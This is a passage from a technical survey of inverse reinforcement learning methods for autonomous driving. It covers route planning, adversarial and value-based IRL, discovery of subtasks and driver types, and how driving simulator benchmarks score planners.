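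A route planner on a road map doesn't need to sample, because a computer can quickly find the best route through even a very large network. The slow step is summing over all the other routes. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) therefore use Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), in which they consider alternative routes only for the next few road segments and assume that the driver takes the best route after that.

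RHIP first uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to compute the reward of the best route from every segment to the destination. These rewards become the starting values V<sup>(0)</sup>. It then applies the soft Bellman update H times:

$$V^{(h)}(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\,r(s,a)+V^{(h-1)}(s')} .$$

The resulting policy chooses each turn by probability for the first H steps, then follows the single best route to the destination. Starting from points along the recorded trip, the program adds up the policy's expected use of each segment and compares the totals with the traveller's actual use. The difference gives the gradient for the reward.

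Changing the horizon H changes the model's assumptions about people. Suppose a left turn leads to one route with a reward of −10, and a right turn leads to two routes with rewards of −10.5 each, which separate later. With H = 1, the model compares only the best route on each side and predicts a left turn 62% of the time. With an unlimited horizon, both routes on the right count, and the probability drops to 45%. With H = 0, the model always chooses the best route, which takes little compute but doesn't allow for human inconsistency.

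Barnes and colleagues got the most accurate routes with a horizon of H = 10, which also trained 70% faster than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. They suggest that people may consider several alternatives for the near part of a journey and plan the rest only roughly. Starting ordinary maximum-entropy IRL from the values computed by Dijkstra's algorithm, without limiting the horizon, reduced training time by only 16%.

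Compressing the road graph also speeds up training. The software reserves space for the same number of exits on every segment, so a few complicated junctions make it waste memory on all the other segments. Splitting these junctions into simpler ones removes the waste. Merging each segment that has only one exit with the next segment removes planning steps that involve no choice. On a test network, the two changes reduced the number of nodes from 124,402 to 84,944 and made training 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on accuracy.

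The full system divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. The road network had about 200 million states, and training took 1.4 GPU-years, spread over many machines.

The 16 to 24% improvement in route quality mentioned earlier is the learned reward's relative gain over a hand-tuned one, which combined travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The share of driving routes that exactly matched the traveller's rose from 42.8% to 49.6% worldwide. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which Barnes and colleagues tested in nine metropolitan areas, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

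RHIP itself accounts for little of that gain. It beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers, so its main benefit was speed. Much of the improvement came from a larger reward model with a separate adjustable number for every road segment. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a usable road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and this model learned to ignore the error. That is valuable in a navigation app, but a car could not apply what the model learned about that road in another town.

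This is also a study of route choice, and RHIP would be harder to use for vehicle control because no equivalent of Dijkstra's algorithm quickly computes the exact value of every position in moving traffic. Planning exactly over a short horizon could still help, but only with a good approximation of what happens beyond it.

### Training the reward and the policy together

Ordinary IRL finds the best policy for each reward before changing the reward again. Guided cost learning, the method of Finn and colleagues, improves the policy only slightly before each new change. It was designed for robots whose dynamics are unknown, and it estimates Z from the robot's own attempts:

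$$Z(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)} .$$

Here q(τ) is the probability density with which the current policy produces trajectory τ, so this is importance weighting again. The estimate is most reliable when the policy produces high-reward trajectories more often, in proportion to e<sup>reward</sup>. Improving the policy therefore also improves the samples. Each round has three steps:

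1. Run the current policy and add its trajectories to the samples.
2. Adjust the reward so that the demonstrations become more likely relative to the samples.
3. Improve the policy a little under the new reward.

Finn and colleagues taught a robot arm to place a plate in a rack and to pour almonds into a cup, using 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. A cost function they wrote by hand for the plate task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate, while the learned reward worked even for new rack positions. In the pouring task, the policy trained alongside the reward transferred 84.7% of the almonds to the cup at new positions, but a new policy trained afterwards on the finished reward transferred only 34%, because the reward was accurate mainly around the trajectories that the first policy had tried.

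Guided cost learning also did poorly on the roundabout data. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, it took 30 to 40 minutes to train, and its trajectories were 3.73 metres from the human's on drives without interaction, rising to 46.70 metres on unfamiliar roads. It was at a disadvantage because it had to learn its own features from 80 drives, while the researchers gave the other methods suitable features. But the results suggest that a flexible reward needs more data than one built from a short list of well-chosen features.

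Adversarial IRL replaces the estimate of Z with a classification task. A neural network called the discriminator looks at each step of driving and estimates the probability that it came from the expert. The policy learns to produce steps that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the discriminator a special form:

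$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)} .$$

The policy's probability π is already known, so training the discriminator adjusts only f. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. Suppose that at some junction the expert brakes half the time and the policy a fifth of the time. A well-trained discriminator has e<sup>f</sup> = 0.5, so D is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71 and the reward for braking is log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. The policy therefore starts to brake more often. Once it brakes half the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero.

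A discriminator without this structure, as in the earlier method generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), can train a policy but leaves no usable reward, because it ends up at 0.5 everywhere. With the structure, f remains, but it is only the logarithm of how often the expert takes each action. A car trained on f would therefore learn when the expert brakes on these roads but not what braking achieves.

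To separate the two, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward g that depends only on the state and a correction h for how promising each state is:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

They prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, each action has a deterministic outcome, and the states are sufficiently connected. In one test of whether g still works after the environment changes, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run and then disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on g crawled forward on the remaining legs and scored 130.3. The policy GAIL had learned before the change failed to move forward and scored −58.8, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

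In driving, passengers care about acceleration and jerk, which a state-only reward can include only if the state records them. Restricting the reward to states also reduced performance on an ordinary imitation task with a simulated running robot, from 1,840 to 892 points.

All these methods also have to run a half-trained policy during training, which for a car means using a simulator. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the policy with a planner but still trains it against a discriminator. The planner samples sequences of actions, predicts their results with a model of the vehicle, and favours those that the discriminator rates as expert-like. A second network estimates the value of what happens beyond the planning horizon. The discriminator uses only changes in state, so the demonstrations don't have to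 include the driver's steering or throttle.

Han and colleagues tried this on a small remote-controlled car, using one recorded real-world trajectory as the demonstration and training entirely in simulation. On its best five laps, the car averaged 0.17 metres from the demonstrated path. GAIL's policy averaged 0.56 metres, and a planner using GAIL's learned reward averaged 0.37. Adding a planner to GAIL's reward therefore helped, and including the planner in training helped further. The car drove at 0.70 metres per second, compared with the expert's 1.0, and there was no traffic.

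Adversarial training is still unreliable, however. Fu and colleagues' version failed to learn the simulated navigation task, so Han and colleagues left it out of the test on the real car. Their own method needs a vehicle model, though a rough one was enough in simulation, and it has to plan continuously while driving. It ran about 10% faster or slower than GAIL, depending on the settings.

### Learning a value function instead

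The last approach avoids the inner loop by reversing the order of the calculation. IRL normally guesses a reward and then computes the value Q(s, a) of each action. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, learn Q directly and work out the reward from it. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives

$$r(s,a,s')=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} .$$

Q also determines the policy, because the probability of an action is e<sup>Q − V</sup>. One network therefore provides both the reward and the policy, with no separate planning problem to solve.

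Rawat and Rust describe a related shortcut that econometricians had found by the 1990s, which is to estimate from the data how often people make each choice and use these frequencies in place of a computed policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten features, this requires solving a system of equations 11 times at the start, instead of again every time the weights change. But errors in the estimated frequencies carry over to the reward, and the states still have to be few enough to list.

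IQ-Learn uses a neural network, so it does not have to list the states. It trains Q to maximise

$$E_{\text{expert}}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,E_{\text{start}}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

The first part raises the implied reward of the expert's steps, and the function φ discourages extreme rewards. The second part lowers the value V of the starting states. Since V counts every available action, lowering it stops the network from giving high values to everything. When actions are continuous, as in steering, computing V exactly is impractical, so IQ-Learn trains a policy network alongside Q to approximate it.

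The method can learn from recordings alone or also practise in a simulator. With a simulator and one demonstration, it scored 5,227 on a simulated walking humanoid, close to the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. On a simpler hopping robot, the rewards it recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. Garg and colleagues mention driving as a possible application but did not test the method on it.

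That correlation applies to the environment where the robot trained. Suppose Q is 2.5 for braking on a dry road, and the car then reaches a state with V = 2.3. If γ = 0.9, the implied reward is 2.5 − 2.07 = 0.43. On a wet road, the same braking leaves the car too close to the vehicle ahead, in a state with V = 1.3. The implied reward rises to 2.5 − 1.17 = 1.33 even though the result is worse, because the Q-value is still the one for a dry road. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards don't transfer easily because they depend on the environment's dynamics.

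A new destination causes a similar difficulty. Barnes and colleagues rejected methods that learn values or policies for route planning because those values or policies would differ for every destination. A reward for each road segment can stay the same.

### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | What it needs | Reusable reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | A sampler that covers what drivers do, and a vehicle model to keep candidates realistic | Yes, as weights on named features, but only for planners that rule out collisions separately |
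| RHIP | A road map with known transitions and a fast shortest-path algorithm | Yes, for any destination on the map |
| Guided cost learning | A robot or simulator for practice | Often only near the trajectories it practised |
| Adversarial IRL | A simulator, and a vehicle model if a planner replaces the policy | Yes, if the reward depends only on the state and the other conditions hold |
| IQ-Learn | Recordings alone, or recordings and a simulator | Only while the dynamics stay the same |

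For a car that already has a planner, sampled candidate trajectories are the most practical choice. They don't require a simulator during training, and engineers can inspect the resulting weights. The main risk is a gap in the candidate set, which engineers can look for by measuring how far each recorded drive is from its nearest candidate. It is harder to check whether an adversarial reward has learned details of the simulator.

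Sampling could also reduce the computation needed to train a context hierarchy. CHIRL plans separately for each context, but candidate trajectories do not depend on the reward, so one set that included left turns, right turns and driving straight on could be used for every context, with only the scores changing. The set would have to include driving on both sides of the road, or it would again lack manoeuvres that British or French drivers make.

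## What if the subtasks and the drivers' aims are not labelled?

CHIRL needs a context label for every step of a recording, but many traffic recordings contain little more than positions and speeds. Suppose a car on a motorway slows down as another car comes up a slip road. The driver may be yielding as almost anyone would there, or may be unusually considerate, and the recording has no label for the subtask or the driver's preferences. A subtask may last a few seconds, while a driver's preferences should last much longer, so researchers have developed separate methods for inferring them.

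### Finding subtasks from changes in motion

In *HIRL*, Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016) look for points where the motion changes in the same way across several demonstrations. This original form of HIRL does not use the context labels that Gao and colleagues supplied when they compared it with CHIRL.

HIRL assumes that within a subtask, the features at the next time step are a fixed linear function of the current ones, plus noise:

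$$x_{t+1}=A_i\,x_t+w_t .$$

A subtask ends where the matrix A<sub>i</sub> changes. HIRL locates these changes without estimating the matrices:

1. It takes a short window of motion around each time step and groups similar windows. The grouping algorithm also chooses the number of groups.
2. It marks a transition wherever one window belongs to a different group from the next.
3. It groups the transitions that occur at similar places and times across the demonstrations. Each of these groups becomes a subgoal.

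The state then gains a list v with one entry per subgoal, which changes from 0 to 1 once the car has reached that subgoal and all earlier ones. This list does the same job as the internal state of a reward machine, but it comes from data. Maximum-entropy IRL learns weights for the ordinary features f and for the list:

$$R(s,a,v)=\theta_f\cdot f(s,a)+\theta_s\cdot v .$$

In this formula, the weights on the ordinary features are the same in every subtask, and progress only adds a bonus. The reward therefore cannot represent a driver who cares more about clearance when reversing than when pulling forward.

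Krishnan and colleagues tested HIRL on simulated parallel parking. The car had to stop between two obstacles, at an angle within 15 degrees of the target, and its steering sometimes jumped by 5 degrees at random. From five demonstrations, HIRL found two intermediate goals, one for positioning the car and one for turning it correctly before reversing. A reinforcement-learning program then trained with the learned reward. In a harder version, the car could not observe its own speed.

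| Reward used for practice | Best success rate, speed visible | Best success rate, speed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for parking, 0 otherwise | 91% | 31% |
| Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL | 95% | 44% |
| Subgoals without IRL | 99% | 93% |
| HIRL | 97% | 96% |

With the speed hidden, the learner may need to drive forwards or backwards from the same position and angle, depending on the stage of the manoeuvre. The list v supplies the missing information, which explains the large gain over ordinary IRL. Most of that gain came from finding the subgoals, since rewarding them without IRL worked almost as well. IRL mainly made training more efficient. With the speed hidden, the HIRL learner collected 2.7 times as much reward over all of training as the learner that used subgoals alone.

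Dividing a task into subgoals can also slow learning. It did so by 60% in a maze with only one route, where ordinary IRL already revealed the path. HIRL also assumes that every demonstration passes through the same subgoals in the same order. This suits parking but not junctions, where recordings would mix left turns, right turns and cars going straight on.

### Skills that several tasks share

*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows the order of subtasks to vary. It gives each recording a hidden task variable C and each time step a hidden skill Z. A high-level policy picks the next skill based on the state, the current skill and the task, and a low-level policy picks the action. Recordings of different tasks can then train the same skill, much as recordings from Britain and France train shared modules in CHIRL.

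A policy could imitate the demonstrations while ignoring both hidden variables, so the training objective has three parts:

$$L=\alpha_1L_{\text{task}}+\alpha_2L_{\text{skill}}+\alpha_3L_{\text{imitation}} .$$

L<sub>task</sub> is high if a separate network can predict from the finished trajectory which task the policy was given. L<sub>skill</sub> is high if another network can predict the current skill from the trajectory so far. L<sub>imitation</sub> comes from adversarial IRL, with a discriminator that scores skills as well as actions. Since the demonstrations have no labels, the two recognition networks predict their tasks and skills, and training uses these predictions as labels. The improved networks then predict the labels again.

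The tests covered three simulated walking or running robots and a simulated kitchen, where a robot had to complete four jobs in a given order. None involved driving. The method reached 78% to 96% of the expert's score. Without the task variable, it reached 21% to 56%, because it learned an average policy for all the tasks.

In a separate navigation test, the method discovered four skills: moving up, down, left and right. They are easy to name because the expert only moved horizontally or vertically, whereas human driving is less regular. The learner also received the task variable during testing, so a car using this method would still need something like a route planner to supply it. Training requires five neural networks, and the researchers had to tune how often to update each one.

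### Yielding or passing, then choosing a path

When two cars meet at a merge, the subtask depends on both drivers. Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model each driver as making a discrete decision d and then choosing a continuous trajectory ξ:

$$p(\xi)=\sum_d P(d)\,p(\xi\mid d).$$

The driver already in the lane decides whether to yield or pass, and the merging driver decides whether to go in front or behind. Keeping these possibilities separate matters because averaging the paths for yielding and passing gives a path straight into the other car.

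Each decision has its own reward for trajectories, with features such as speed, acceleration, jerk and distance to other cars. The reward for merging in front also includes courtesy, measured as the extra cost that the manoeuvre imposes on the other driver. Sun and colleagues fit these rewards with the quadratic approximation described earlier, then use a second round of IRL to learn the probability of each decision from two features. The first measures how the direction from one car to the other rotates, which distinguishes going in front from going behind. The second is the cost of the best trajectory available under that decision, so a driver is less likely to pass if every way of passing has a high cost.

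Sun and colleagues divided the training recordings by decision before fitting the model. This is much easier than labelling intentions in advance, because after a merge anyone can see who went first. The decision is unknown only when an autonomous car needs to predict it.

The data were 134 merges on Interstate 80 in California, 80 for training and 54 for testing. From the test merges, Sun and colleagues took 2,000 short extracts and asked each model for the probabilities of four possible motions, one of which was what the driver had really done. Lower scores are better:

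| Error | Hidden Markov model | Neural network | Two-level IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little probability on the real motion | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| False alarms about aggressive motions | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Failure to detect dangerous motions | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.070 |
| Total | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.205 |

Two-level IRL had the best total but was the worst at recognising what the driver would do. The first row is an average squared error, so the typical shortfall was about 33 percentage points for two-level IRL and 24 for the neural network. Two-level IRL's lead depends on how the metric weights the other two kinds of error.

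On 20 longer trajectories, the predicted path was on average 0.62 metres from the real one over three seconds. Sun and colleagues do not give this figure for the other models. Their model takes the other car's future path as an input. This is reasonable when an autonomous car predicts how another driver will react to it, because the car knows its own plan, but it makes prediction from recordings easier. Sun and colleagues did not use the rewards to drive a car.

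### Several kinds of driver in one dataset

Drivers in the same situation can want different things. A mixture model assumes that there are K kinds of driver, each with its own reward R<sub>k</sub> and a share π<sub>k</sub> of the population. The probability of a recorded drive τ is then

$$p(\tau)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,p(\tau\mid R_k).$$

Nobody knows which drives belong together, so the usual method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps:

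1. For each drive, compute the probability that it came from each group, which is π<sub>k</sub> p(τ | R<sub>k</sub>) divided by the sum above.
2. Fit each group's reward again, counting every drive in proportion to its probability of belonging to that group, and update the shares.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) credits Babes and colleagues (2011) with this use of EM, and Choi and Kim (2012) with a version that also infers the number of groups. It notes that EM-based IRL has been limited to discrete states with few features. The inner loop also has to run for every group.

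EM can find groups that fit well but have no special claim to be right. Return to the 100 drivers behind the lorry, of whom 30 moved over at once, 50 waited for a gap and 20 stayed behind. Here are two ways to divide them into equal halves:

| Group | Over at once | Wait | Stay | Weight on progress | Weight on cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hurried" | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.39 | −2.55 |
| A2, "patient" | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.69 | −3.18 |
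| B1, "inconsiderate" | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| B2, "considerate" | 20% | 70% | 10% | 1.95 | −5.14 |

Both divisions average out to 30%, 50% and 20%, so they give the recordings the same likelihood as each other and as the earlier single reward with no groups. If EM starts from division A, a driver who moved over at once has an 83% probability of being "hurried". Fitting the rewards again returns the same two groups, so EM stops immediately, as it also does if it starts from division B.

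The choice of division matters for safety. Under division A, all drivers dislike forcing others to brake, while under division B, half of them slightly enjoy it. An engineer who wanted a polite car might choose A2, which cuts in 10% of the time, or B2, which cuts in 20% of the time.

Recording the same drivers twice would help, but recording more drivers once each would not. Under division A, a driver who moved over immediately has a 43% chance of doing so again in the same situation, compared with 33% under division B and 30% if there are no groups. But a camera above a short stretch of motorway will usually record each driver only once.

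Some methods group the behaviour before learning any rewards. *HAD-Gen* (2025) adds up each vehicle's features over its trajectory, sorts vehicles into driving styles and then uses IRL to learn one reward per style. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone and Oliehoek, 2026) instead trains a neural network to represent similar trajectories in similar ways. This method does not need the number of groups in advance, and it grouped trajectories and learned rewards better than another method that did. Grouping first makes the computation easier, but similar motion can still come from different aims. For example, a cautious driver in light traffic may look like a hurried one in a queue.

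### One social angle per driver

Instead of sorting drivers into groups, some researchers place them on a continuous scale. Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, describes how someone weighs their own benefit against other people's. As an angle α, it gives the reward

$$R_\alpha=\cos\alpha\;R_{\text{own}}+\sin\alpha\;R_{\text{others}} .$$

A driver at 0° considers only their own reward, one at 45° weights both equally, and one at 90° considers only other people's.

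*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) infers this angle for each nearby driver from three seconds of motion. It uses Bayesian IRL, which keeps a probability for every possible angle and updates these probabilities as new motion arrives. A second model then predicts the next five seconds from the past motion, the angle and the autonomous car's own plan. Counting only the closest of several predictions, its average errors on two motorway datasets were 0.28 and 0.24 metres, compared with 0.35 and 0.31 for the best earlier method.

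Better predictions do not show that the angle measures a lasting preference. Zhou and colleagues assume that it stays constant during a short interaction, but it changes within several seconds in their own example of a merge on Interstate 80. The angle of the driver already in the lane starts near 0°, climbs to about 135° while the other car merges, and drops to about 22° afterwards. At 135°, the weight on the driver's own reward is −0.71, which taken literally means that the driver wants to do badly. More likely, the driver was yielding and then stopped, so the angle seems to have captured the subtask.

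A single angle also leaves out how strongly a driver cares about anything, since dividing both weights by ten does not change the angle. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that using the angle confuses reckless drivers, who care little about themselves or others, with selfish ones. It adds that drivers usually cannot know where others are going, so they can realistically care only about things like other people's safety and comfort.

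### Choosing the social angle in advance

A mixture model produces several rewards but no basis for choosing which one the car should use. In *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Koev, 2026), the designer chooses the social angle before training. The thesis builds on IQ-Learn, which learns action values and derives the reward from them.

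Koev first wrote two rewards by hand. One covers the car's own progress, speed, collisions and arrival. The other is positive when the car slows near a junction to let others through and negative when it makes them brake. The formula above combines them into R<sub>α</sub>, and training adds a penalty for departing from it:

$$L=L_{\text{IQ}}+E\big[(r-\lambda R_\alpha)^2\big].$$

Here r is the reward implied by IQ-Learn, and λ controls the strength of the target. In the experiments, R<sub>α</sub> used totals over the rest of the drive instead of single-step rewards, so r is hard to interpret as an ordinary reward.

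The demonstrations came from simulated experts trained at 0°, 45° and 90°, in equal numbers. On a 5 by 5 grid with one other car, the car trained with plain IQ-Learn waited four steps until the other car had cleared the junction. With the penalty, it never waited at a target of 0°, waited once at 45° and waited four times at 90°.

A 7 by 7 grid added random traffic and a choice of three speeds. Plain IQ-Learn and the 90° version both stopped before the junction and never crossed, even when the road was empty. The 0° version drove through at full speed regardless of traffic. The 45° version stopped when another car was one cell away and sometimes crossed when the car was further off. For the 0° target, a penalty strength λ of up to 0.5 changed almost nothing, while values of 1 or more worked reliably.

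The last test used a simulated four-way junction without traffic lights. The car chose among three target speeds, and the simulator steered.

| Policy | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IQ-Learn | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Target 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Expert trained at 0° | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Target 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Expert trained at 45° | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Target 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% |
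| Expert trained at 90° | 29% | 0% | 71% |

The target clearly changed the driving, but the evidence that it made the car safer is weak. Koev prefers 45° partly because the car had fewer collisions than at 0°, but it also completed fewer crossings at 45°. Among drives that ended in a collision or an arrival, 33% were collisions at 45°, compared with 35% at 0°.

The experts learned directly from R<sub>α</sub>, without demonstrations, and at 0° and 45° they arrived more often than the IQ-Learn versions. Anyone who can already compute both hand-written rewards may therefore not need IRL in this setting. The method would be more useful if human recordings contained driving skills that those rewards leave out, but these experiments could not test that.

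Koev checks the result by computing an angle from the rewards the car collects. For the 45° target, this angle was 39° on the larger grid and 30° at the simulated junction. But the rewards a driver collects need not have the same ratio as the weights the driver puts on them. For example, the average returns Koev reports for the junction experts give an angle of only about 8° for the 45° expert. A regulator therefore could not rely on such an angle to confirm that a car has the social attitude its maker declared.

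Koev also expects IQ-Learn to learn some bad intent from contaminated data, which mixes a few malicious drives with many safe ones, and so to crash more often. Both this prediction and the idea that the penalty would prevent the problem remain untested, because there was no time to run the planned experiments.

### Labels or discovered groups?

Labelling takes work, and mistakes in the labels affect the reward. In the earlier lane example, British drivers spent 95% of their time on the left, which gave the left lane an advantage of 2.94. If a tenth of the recordings labelled British were really French, the advantage would fall to 1.82, and the model would drive on the right 14% of the time instead of 5%.

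Discovering groups automatically avoids the work of labelling, but engineers then have to find out what each group means. Koev warns that when neural networks represent the rewards, the groups often reflect quirks of the clustering instead of recognisable driving styles. A safety engineer can write a test for "right turn in left-hand traffic", but not for "group 3" until someone has worked out when the car will use it.

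Letting groups differ only in their preferences is a partial safeguard. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a method that learns constraints shared by all the experts and separate reward weights for each group. A shared ban on forcing others to brake sharply would rule out some of what group B1 does, whatever its weights. So far the method has been tested only in a grid world.

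For driving, it makes sense to use labels where they are easy to get and to search for groups only in what is left. The country determines the traffic rule, the route gives the intended turn, and the end of a merge shows who yielded. EM could also start from these labels and flag recordings that fit another group much better, which would catch many of the mislabelled French drives. Differences between drivers are harder to label, and the most useful data on them would be repeated recordings of the same people in similar traffic.

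## What do driving simulators measure, and what do they miss?

Koev counted collisions and arrivals at a simulated junction, and the CHIRL study measured the distance between two paths. Because these measures differ, they don't show which method drives better. Simulators with standard tests make comparison easier, but each leaves out part of driving, and a good score does not prove that the reward function is right.

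| Simulator | What it simulates | What researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| highway-env | Simple vehicles on a flat road | No standard score; often collisions and speed |
| CARLA with Bench2Drive | Artificial towns, with camera images, vehicle physics and weather | Driving score and success rate on 220 short routes |
| nuPlan | Traffic recorded in four cities, as boxes on a map | One score for safety, progress, speed limits and comfort, usually over 15 seconds |
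| NAVSIM | Four seconds of recorded traffic after a real camera view | A similar score for a single plan |
| Waymax | Nine-second extracts of recorded traffic | Separate rates for collisions, leaving the road and so on |

*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) compares its simulator with 18 others and lists highway-env as having no simulated sensors, expert recordings or real-world data. The built-in reward in highway-env adds points for speed and for keeping right, and subtracts points for a crash. The simulator is fast and convenient for a first experiment, but a high total reward only means that the car did well on another hand-written reward.

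CARLA is far more detailed. It models wheel friction, suspension and the car's centre of mass, and simulates cameras, radar and laser scanners, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025). Bench2Drive adds a standard set of routes, each about 150 metres long with one dangerous situation. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, and a route counts as a success only if this score is 100%. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) notes that the tested policies have already seen the towns during training, so success there is weak evidence of how they would drive in new places.

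Bench2Drive also reports efficiency and comfort, but these scores can mislead when read alone. In the results that *CLEAR* (2026) lists, the planner VAD succeeded on 15% of routes, half as many as TCP-traj, but scored 46 for comfort against TCP-traj's 18. Bench2Drive's short routes also make success rates higher than they would be on longer routes. A car that handles nine in ten dangerous situations would pass about 90% of the short routes. On longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark with 5 to 21 such situations per route, the same car would complete about 59% of routes with 5 situations and 11% of those with 21 without a failure, if failures are independent.

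### Scoring a drive past the lorry

nuPlan starts each test from a moment in 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The planner receives the positions of surrounding objects directly, so the test mostly leaves out errors of perception. The data also exclude night and heavy rain. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, score a closed-loop drive in two parts, which amount to

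$$S=m_{\text{collision}}\,m_{\text{area}}\,m_{\text{direction}}\,m_{\text{progress}}\times\frac{5T+5P+4L+2C}{16}.$$

The multipliers are normally 1. The score drops to zero if the car hits a road user through its own fault, leaves the drivable area, drives more than six metres into oncoming traffic, or covers less than 20% of the expert's distance. Hitting one object, such as a traffic cone, or driving two to six metres into oncoming traffic halves the score.

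T depends on time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit something if both kept their speed and heading. According to *Driving is a Game* (2025), T is 1 if this time stays above 0.95 seconds and 0 otherwise. P is the distance covered as a share of the expert's, L falls as speeding gets worse, and C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within set limits. Karnchanachari and colleagues print the formula without the division by 16, but they describe the second part as a weighted average.

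Suppose the recorded driver overtakes the slow lorry and covers 300 metres in 15 seconds. A tested car covers the same distance but comes within 0.8 seconds of hitting the lorry before it moves over. Its score is (0 + 5 + 4 + 2)/16 = 0.69. Other drives compare as follows:

| Tested car | Multipliers | T | P | L | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes with a safe gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
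| Overtakes after a near miss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| The same, and clips a traffic cone | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Stays behind the lorry for 180 m | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Crawls for 75 m | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Crawls for 55 m | 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On nuPlan, a car that crawls along a motorway at 18 km/h scores higher than one that overtakes normally but has a single near miss. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics reward conservative driving. The scoring formula also has no term for courtesy. A car that pulls out and forces someone in the left lane to brake can still score 1.00, provided the time to collision stays above the threshold. A learned reward that penalises cut-ins therefore earns no credit for courtesy on nuPlan.

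NAVSIM uses a similar score for a much shorter test. The planner sees real sensor data once and proposes four seconds of motion, and a controller then steers a simulated car along that plan. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives the score as

$$\text{PDMS}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}.$$

NC is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user and 0.5 after one with a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. TTC and C work much as in nuPlan, and EP compares the car's progress with an estimate of how far a rule-based planner could safely get. The formula applies to one scene at a time, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against using it on averages. The formula would give 80.1 if applied to the published averages for TransFuser, a planner that combines cameras and a laser scanner, but the real score is 84.0.

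Most recorded driving is too easy to separate good planners from bad ones. A car that continued at the same speed and heading scored 79% on the full recordings, compared with 91% for the human drivers. NAVSIM therefore removed the scenes that such a car could handle, which cut the car's score to 22%.

NAVSIM's second version adds terms for driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and a further measure of comfort (*SparseDriveV2*, 2026). It also tests the planner on artificial views prepared in advance, but the car still never drives continuously on its own plans. The benchmark gives the most weight to the views closest to where the first plan ended, then multiplies their weighted score by the first plan's score (*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, 2026).

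### A small error, repeated

An open-loop test evaluates each plan separately. Suppose a planner makes a new plan every half second, and each plan moves the car 0.1 metres too far left in its first half second, then runs parallel to the lane. If the test returns the car to the recorded path before each plan, as the Volkswagen playback tests did, the error never exceeds 0.1 metres.

In a closed-loop test, each plan starts where the last one left the car, so the car executes the offset again at every replan. If the planner also corrects a share k of the deviation it has already built up, the offset e after each replan is

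$$e_{n+1}=(1-k)\,e_n+0.1 .$$

| Time | Open-loop error | No correction | Corrects 10% | Corrects 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.1 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 2 s | 0.1 m | 0.40 m | 0.34 m | 0.19 m |
| 4 s | 0.1 m | 0.80 m | 0.57 m | 0.20 m |
| 10 s | 0.1 m | 2.00 m | 0.88 m | 0.20 m |

A car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. With a planner that makes no correction, the car reaches the lane line after four seconds. With a planner that makes a 10% correction, it takes about eight seconds, and with one that makes a 50% correction, it never reaches the line. All three planners have the same open-loop error because the test never puts them in a position where they need to recover.

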